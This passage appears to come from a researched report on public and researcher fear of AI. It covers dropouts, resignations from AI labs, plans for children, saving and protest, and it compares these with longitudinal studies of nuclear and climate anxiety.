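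That calculation leaves out the possibility that he is wrong. If automation takes 30 years, someone who drops out will spend most of their working life without a degree. It also depends on employers offering the same jobs to people without degrees, which is more likely for a gifted programmer than for a trainee nurse. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years because problems such as reasoning errors remained unsolved. His objection looks weaker after the mathematical results of October 2026, but a student who doubts Marcus could still prefer a leave of absence to dropping out permanently, because it keeps their place open.

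There seems to be no published count of students who have left college because of AI, though stories like Blair's have led to talk of a wave of dropouts. Overall enrolment figures don't suggest a large wave. Undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center. It fell by 0.7% among 18-year-olds and 0.8% among those aged 21 to 24, but changes that small could easily come from a smaller birth cohort, the cost of tuition or a drop in foreign students. In *Americans may have soured on college*, Barshay (2026) found that Americans' opinion of college had worsened much more than their behaviour had changed, with total enrolment rising from 2022 to 2024.

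These figures also don't rule out a small number of students leaving because they expected AI to kill them. In autumn 2025, about 606,100 undergraduates were studying computer science at four-year colleges. If 500 had left for this reason, they would have made up less than 0.1% of the total, too few to notice in any national table. To count them, universities would have to ask departing students why they left and include AI among the possible answers.

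Worry about AI also leads some people to enroll in college. In Gallup's survey, 12% of students said that concern about AI's effect on the job market was an important reason they had enrolled. SurveyMonkey found that 33% of students thought AI had made a degree less worthwhile, while 30% thought it had made one more worthwhile. Students who stay in college because they see a degree as protection may outnumber, by several to one, those who drop out because they think the future is too short.

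### Joining and leaving AI safety

Blair also joined AI safety out of fear, as did the 24-year-old who cried at night over superintelligent machines and now works in the field. These are individual cases, and most people who join probably have several motives, including curiosity, friends and the excitement that Luisa Rodriguez remembered. No organisation seems to publish figures on how many people apply because they are frightened.

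Spencer Greenberg found that 45% of his respondents had considered cutting back or leaving. That is at most a stated intention, and there is no record of how many did either. The departures known to the public are those that people chose to make public.

Jacob Coxon's post was the most widely read. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as writing of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." A person could make this accusation whether or not they were distressed.

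Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), but he was still leading Anthropic's alignment science at the time. Two colleagues with similar views of the danger thus made opposite decisions about their jobs, so resigning is a poor measure of how afraid someone is. They may have disagreed about whether someone inside the company can still make it safer. Clients of therapists who treat AI safety workers also disagree about this.

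David Robinson's reasons for leaving OpenAI were even more clearly about how the company was run. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 of its launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear power plant. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

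One way to distinguish moral protest from distress is to ask what would fix the problem. Slower, more careful launches would address Robinson's complaint, but they would do much less for an exhausted researcher who can't stop thinking about extinction at the weekend and might need six months off whatever the company does. Many people presumably have both problems, since working for an employer one considers reckless is itself stressful. But Coxon and Robinson gave moral reasons in public, and it would be wrong to treat either man as a patient because he resigned.

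In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on people who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. If employees take his advice, resignations will rise even without an increase in distress. People who leave because they can't cope will be harder to identify. Someone who takes sick leave and then finds a job in another industry has no reason to post about it, and their former employer has good reason to keep the details private.

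### Children

Almost all the evidence about AI and family plans consists of remarks by people in the field. For example, Rodriguez spoke on the 80,000 Hours podcast about having to decide whether to delay or skip having children.

She gave work as her reason, since a baby would take up much of the years that might matter most. She didn't mention the fear that a child would never grow up, which is a different and probably more painful reason for not having one. Other couples may wait because they expect AI to take one of their jobs. Birth records would look the same in all these cases, and also for couples who wait because they can't afford a bigger flat.

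No survey seems to show how common any of these reasons is. A good one would ask people who have postponed having children for their reasons before it mentions AI, since mentioning AI first could lead them to blame it. It would also need to include people outside AI safety for comparison, because educated professionals in their late twenties often put off having children anyway.

The risk of postponing children depends on age. A 27-year-old who waits three years to see what happens will probably still be able to have children at 30, but a 38-year-old who waits as long might never be able to. Someone who delays because of a forecast is relying on it being right, and the AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026 alone.

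### How much to save if the world might end

Evidence about money is even scarcer. Ivanov's client Alex wondered whether to bother saving, but one man's doubts don't show that people change their behavior. No survey or bank record seems to show that people who fear AI save less for retirement or spend sooner. However, one can estimate how much the fear ought to change these decisions.

Suppose Hanne inherits €90,000 and wants to spend it over two decades. To keep the calculation simple, assume she earns no interest and an extra euro is worth half as much to her in a decade when she has twice as much to spend. If she is sure of living through both decades, she should save half the money, €45,000, for the second.

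Now suppose she believes there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone within ten years. Each euro she saves has only an 80% chance of being any use to her. She should keep moving money into the first decade until one more euro is worth the same in either. That happens when she spends €50,000 and saves €40,000:

1 / 50,000 = 0.8 × (1 / 40,000)

Allowing for a one in five chance that everybody dies reduces her savings by €5,000, or about a ninth. If she instead spent everything in the first decade, she would have a four in five chance of being alive with nothing left.

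The general rule, where p is the chance that the savings will matter, is

share to save = p / (1 + p)

| Chance that savings will matter | Amount Hanne saves out of €90,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | €45,000 |
| 80% | €40,000 |
| 50% | €30,000 |
| 20% | €15,000 |

The lower rows are relevant because savings could become useless even without extinction. Like Alex, Hanne might think that AI could make everyone so rich that €40,000 hardly matters. If she gives that a 30% chance, on top of the 20% for catastrophe, there is only a 50% chance that her savings will matter, but she should still put aside a third of the money.

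Someone who expects AI to wreck the job market, however, has a reason to save more than other people do, even if the same person also worries about extinction. If AI takes Hanne's job and she doesn't become rich, her savings will have to replace her wages, and each euro will be worth far more to her than it is in the calculation.

Interest strengthens the case for saving. Suppose a 25-year-old puts €1,000 into a pension that grows by 4% a year after inflation. After 40 years it will be worth about €4,800. If there is a 20% chance of catastrophe in the first ten years and none afterwards, the average over all outcomes is about €3,840. If the same 20% risk returns every decade, the chance of reaching 65 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, and the average is about €1,970, which is still nearly twice what she put in.

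Nobody can work out exactly how much to save from these sums alone. A person with a serious illness, high-interest debts or no money for rent has better uses for €1,000 than a pension, and people differ in how much they value the present. But an estimate of 20% justifies only a modest change. Someone who stops saving altogether, or borrows heavily because they expect nobody to be around to collect the debt, is acting as if the chance were close to 100%.

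### Protest and the attack on Sam Altman's house

Some people respond to AI by trying to stop it. Coxon's post and Robinson's essay were both protests, and people can also join a campaign or write to a politician. Taking action calmed several of Greenberg's respondents, so a campaign may attract frightened people and then leave them calmer. It will also attract people who were never frightened but think the companies are behaving badly, so the number of protesters would not show how many people are in distress.

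Some young people also resist AI at work. Futurism's *Usually, Young People Embrace New Technology* cites a survey in which 44% of Gen Z workers admitted to sabotaging their employers' use of AI. The figure is self-reported, and it could mean very little if ignoring a new chatbot counted as sabotage. Workers said they feared losing their jobs, but they also cited security holes and the extra work that AI systems made for them. These last two reasons suggest annoyance with bad tools rather than distress about the future.

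In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Futurism identified the attacker as a 20-year-old man from Texas who had reportedly written that he was concerned about the risk AI could pose to humanity. This second-hand report does not establish his state of mind or why he turned to violence when other people with the same concern do not.

Futurism described the attack as "dovetailing" with Gallup's finding that young people had become angrier about AI. Gallup had not asked them about extinction or violence, and one man's crime is not evidence about other angry young people.

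## What longer studies of nuclear and climate fear add

After the Berlin crisis of 1961, two American psychologists separately surveyed people aged 10 to 18 and found that many expected a nuclear war. Research on fear of AI is much newer, and nearly all of it measured people only once. Older fields can have similar limits. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, identified 256 articles published since the Cold War but found only some evidence that the field was moving beyond scattered, one-off studies. But a few researchers went back to the same people years later, and others found out how much their questions had shaped the answers.

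### Did the questions create the fear?

In September 1983 three children told a committee of the US House of Representatives that they were afraid of nuclear war. One, aged 16, thought about the bomb almost every day and wondered whether she should have children, as Mirga (1983) reported in *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears*. The psychiatrist John Mack told the committee that such fears were not unusual. In one study, about half of high-school students had said that nuclear developments affected their plans and thoughts about marriage.

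Mack had run that study with William Beardslee, using a questionnaire that dealt only with nuclear matters, so the students knew what the researchers were interested in. Beardslee (1986) admitted in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* that this may have affected their answers.

Critics were harsher. Republicans on the committee called the hearing politically motivated. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* repeated a charge that such surveys were mostly the work of amateurs and served a political purpose. The article had a political purpose too, since it was attacking the teaching of nuclear issues in schools. But The Harvard Crimson (1984) considered the researchers' aims reasonable and still thought their conclusions went far beyond their evidence.

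Other researchers asked in less leading ways, and their results varied widely. The first two rows below come from Thompson (1992), in *The Prospect of Nuclear War*, and the rest from Beardslee's review.

| Who answered | How researchers asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US college students, 1965 | No prompt about nuclear war | 7.6% mentioned it |
| US college students, 1986 | The same | 18.1% mentioned it |
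| Chicago pupils, 1983–84 | General question about the world's problems | About 20% mentioned nuclear war or energy |
| Toronto pupils, 1984 | Name your three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace |
| The same Toronto pupils | Rate nine listed worries | 63% called nuclear war very important |
| Californian pupils, 1983 | Rate 20 listed worries | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war |
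| Finns aged 12 to 18, early 1980s | Name your three main fears | 81% named war |

The two Toronto figures are the easiest to compare because the same pupils gave both answers. The share rose from 51% to 63% when pupils saw nuclear war on a list, even though the 51% covered war of any kind. Prompts clearly affect the answers, but unprompted questions can miss real fear.

The Finnish result is hard to attribute to leading questions, because the survey was mainly about health and living conditions and teenagers named their fears in their own words. But the survey came by post, so some may have read the later questions about war before answering.

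The best evidence that fear grew comes from the University of Michigan, which asked more than 16,000 final-year pupils the same questions every year. The share of boys who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2% in 1976 to 31.2% in 1982, and the girls' answers changed in much the same way. A badly worded question might inflate the figure every year, but it wouldn't explain a fourfold rise.

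The psychiatrist Robert Coles thought questionnaires were the wrong method. The Harvard Crimson reported that he had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times each. He found some fear of the bomb among well-off children, but Black children in a poor part of Boston talked about drugs and a future without work. He said that one always has to ask which people are frightened.

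Beardslee replied that Coles had not explained how he chose the children. He also pointed out that in the Michigan survey, 46% of Black pupils and 34% of white pupils expected nuclear or biological annihilation in their lifetimes. These figures are good evidence against the claim that only privileged children took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence against Coles's observation about what children brought up themselves, because a pupil can expect annihilation and still worry mostly about other things.

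Most adults seem to have done that. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. In one local survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. Nationally, about 70% thought their own chances of surviving one were poor. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it. Some American voters responded similarly to AI in 2026, telling pollsters that it would probably end humanity but leaving it off their list of important issues.

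One economic study suggests that fear of nuclear war led people to save less. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compared 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. The private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war was likely was 10 percentage points higher.

That effect looks too big to take literally. Suppose people save 10% of their income on average, and one person in ten starts to expect a world war. If those people stopped saving completely, the average rate would fall only to 9%. For it to fall by 4.1 points, they would have to spend 31% more than they earned. Either people who didn't say a war was likely had also become more worried, or the countries with more fear of war differed in some other way that reduced saving.

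### Frightened teenagers in Finland, five years later

In 1986 no study had shown that fear of nuclear war caused serious mental illness, and Beardslee called for researchers to follow young people over time. A Finnish team began to do so in 1990 and reported the results in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004).

Between 4 December 1990 and 16 January 1991, just before the Gulf War began, pupils at ten Finnish high schools reported how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. In 1995 they completed the General Health Questionnaire, which screens for common problems such as anxiety and depression. The researchers excluded 23 people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier, leaving 626.

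| Fear of nuclear war at the start | People | High symptom score in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 (0.88–2.05) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 (1.26–3.21) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. Among those who had been afraid at least weekly, 59 had a high score and 82 didn't, so their odds of a high score were 59 / 82, or about 0.72. For those who had never been afraid, the odds were about 0.32. The odds ratio was 2.27, and adjusting for other risk factors reduced it to 2.01. The adjusted ratio corresponds to a rise in risk from 24% to about 39%, which is less than double.

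Poikolainen and colleagues tested many other explanations, including sex, age, social class, social support, self-esteem, life events, physical symptoms, and a general tendency towards anxiety or depression. Of these, only general anxiety and an "immature" way of dealing with stress, such as denial or blaming others, remained in the final calculation. General anxiety was a much stronger predictor than fear of nuclear war. The most anxious group had 4.48 times the odds of the least anxious group.

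This is better evidence than any cross-sectional study of AI anxiety can provide, because the fear came before the symptom score. It still doesn't establish that the fear caused the symptoms. The pupils didn't take the General Health Questionnaire in 1990, so some who had never sought help may already have been unwell. The team also didn't ask how often the pupils feared other things, and those who worried every week about their parents dying might have had just as many symptoms in 1995.

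By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and the danger presumably seemed less urgent. If the threat itself had been keeping people unwell, one might expect many to have recovered. The link persisted, which fits slightly better with a lasting vulnerability, though a frightening adolescence could also have long-term effects. Poikolainen and colleagues accept both possibilities.

Only 47% of the original respondents agreed to the follow-up, but they were similar to the rest on nearly every measure. Of those who agreed, 92% answered in 1995. Most of those who had been afraid every week did not have a high score five years later.

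A later German survey also gives reason to doubt that nuclear fear is special. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Fear of nuclear war was associated with higher odds of probable depression (odds ratio 1.22), but so was fear of conventional war (1.25). How often people are afraid may matter more than what they fear.

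### Climate fear and the comfort of action

In 2021 Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Finland, the United States, Nigeria and the Philippines. *Hope and Fear*, a study of Californian adolescents, summarises the results: 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% found the future frightening, and 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Climate change made 39% hesitant to have children.

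Pollsters have asked much less about how AI affects daily life or family plans, so Hickman's questions are worth copying. However, the 45% doesn't show how often or how badly people's lives suffered. That people are hesitant to have children also doesn't mean they have decided against it, and naming climate change in the question may have raised the share who said they were hesitant.

*Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, published in August 2026, measured climate distress twice, a year apart. The average fell only slightly, from 18.77 to 18.19, or about a twentieth of the standard deviation. Climate distress therefore doesn't seem to fade quickly by itself, although some people could have improved while others got worse. The young Australians were also more "concerned" (an average rating of 2.22) than "scared" (1.29), which is another reason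 not to treat concern about AI as fear.

Several of Spencer Greenberg's respondents said that working on a danger had calmed them. Climate research is divided on whether taking action has this effect. *Children's Coping in Disasters*, a 2025 review, cites early interview research in listing action among the strategies that tend to help children cope. It also lists seeking information, though therapists who treat AI safety workers describe clients who check the news compulsively. In *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change*, a 2022 interview study, young people who considered themselves activists seemed more likely to describe anxiety. Surveys of nuclear fear found something similar. Beardslee reports that Finnish teenagers who believed they could help prevent war were more anxious than those who thought nothing could change.

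These findings could be true even if action reduces fear. Suppose one student rates her climate fear at eight out of ten and another rates his at four. She joins a campaign and her fear drops to six, while he does nothing and stays at four. A survey afterwards would show that the activist is more anxious, even though activism reduced her fear. According to *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, a 2025 trial of a short video intervention, research increasingly suggests that climate anxiety often prompts action, which would produce this pattern.

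Researchers would need to measure fear before and after people join a campaign to learn whether action relieves it. The effect may also depend on whether people think the action works, since a campaign that seems pointless might just as easily make someone feel worse. In the Australian study, 71.5% did not think their own actions were making a difference to climate change.

### A study of many crises that left out AI

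The German COPSY study has surveyed families eight times since 2020, inviting back earlier participants and adding new ones. About 1,600 families took part in autumn 2025. *Current global crises and youth mental health in Germany* (Kaman, Devine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of the young people were at least moderately worried about wars, 57% about the economic crisis and 49% about the climate.

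Adolescents also answered four questions about how current crises might damage their future, each scored from 0 to 3. Those whose average score was one point higher had 1.8 times the odds of mental health problems and 3.4 times the odds of anxiety symptoms. One point is a large difference, a third of the whole scale. If adolescents with a given score had a 25% chance of anxiety symptoms, those scoring one point higher would have a chance of about 53%.

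The gap between 1.8 and 3.4 may partly reflect who filled in the forms. Parents reported the mental health problems, while the adolescents reported both their fears for the future and their anxiety symptoms. An adolescent who felt gloomy that day, or who tends to agree with worrying statements, would score higher on both. Fear about the future is also a kind of anxiety, so some overlap is inevitable.

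Even with age and sex included, the models explained little of the difference between troubled and contented teenagers. Their pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well a model accounts for differences between people, ranged from 0.06 to 0.19, where 1 would be perfect. Although COPSY runs over many years, Kaman and colleagues calculated these links from the 2025 answers alone, so the results can't show which came first.

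The trends over time don't suggest a simple link either. Worries about crises increased between 2022 and 2024, but young people's mental health improved in 2022 and 2023. Their recovery from the pandemic could easily have outweighed any harm from the news.

The researchers asked about worries over the pandemic, wars, the economy, the climate, terrorism, social division and migration. They also asked whether adolescents used AI (63% did) and what for, but not whether they worried about it. In the same survey, 30% feared that they might not be able to finish school or have the career they wanted. Some of them were probably thinking of AI, but the survey didn't measure how many. If the next wave of COPSY included AI in the list of worries, researchers could track worry about AI in families whose mental health the study has already recorded for years.

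### Where AI differs

The Toronto pupils mostly felt that they had no influence over nuclear war but did have some over their jobs and careers. AI threatens careers as well as survival, so people who fear it may feel they have no control over either. Studies of nuclear fear are therefore probably more useful for understanding the dread of extinction than for understanding students' fear that their degrees will be worthless. Research on unemployment may be a better guide to that second fear.

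People who fear AI also use it, and many expect it to cure diseases or make everyone rich, whereas hardly anyone in 1983 expected anything good from nuclear war. These hopes could soften the fear, or they could make it harder to talk about, since a friend who loves the technology may respond by pointing to its benefits.

Nuclear war never had an expected date, but forecasters predict when advanced AI will arrive, and some of the predicted years are close. The Finnish researchers first asked about fear in 1990 and published their five-year results in 2004. On that schedule, a study of AI fear that began now would appear in 2040, long after the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform human researchers. To keep up, researchers would have to survey people every few months and publish quickly. They could also learn whether people feel relieved when a predicted year passes without disaster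 or adopt a later one, which the nuclear studies couldn't show.

Finally, some of the people who are afraid of AI are building it. Beardslee wrote that Americans and Soviet citizens might see themselves as both victims and perpetrators, because their taxes paid for the weapons. An engineer who trains AI models is involved far more directly. The closest nuclear parallel is the physicists, such as Eugene Rabinowitch, who, according to Fiske, described a vision of skyscrapers crashing under a burning sky. But the surveys of nuclear fear mostly covered schoolchildren, students and the general public, who had no weapons work to feel guilty about or resign from.
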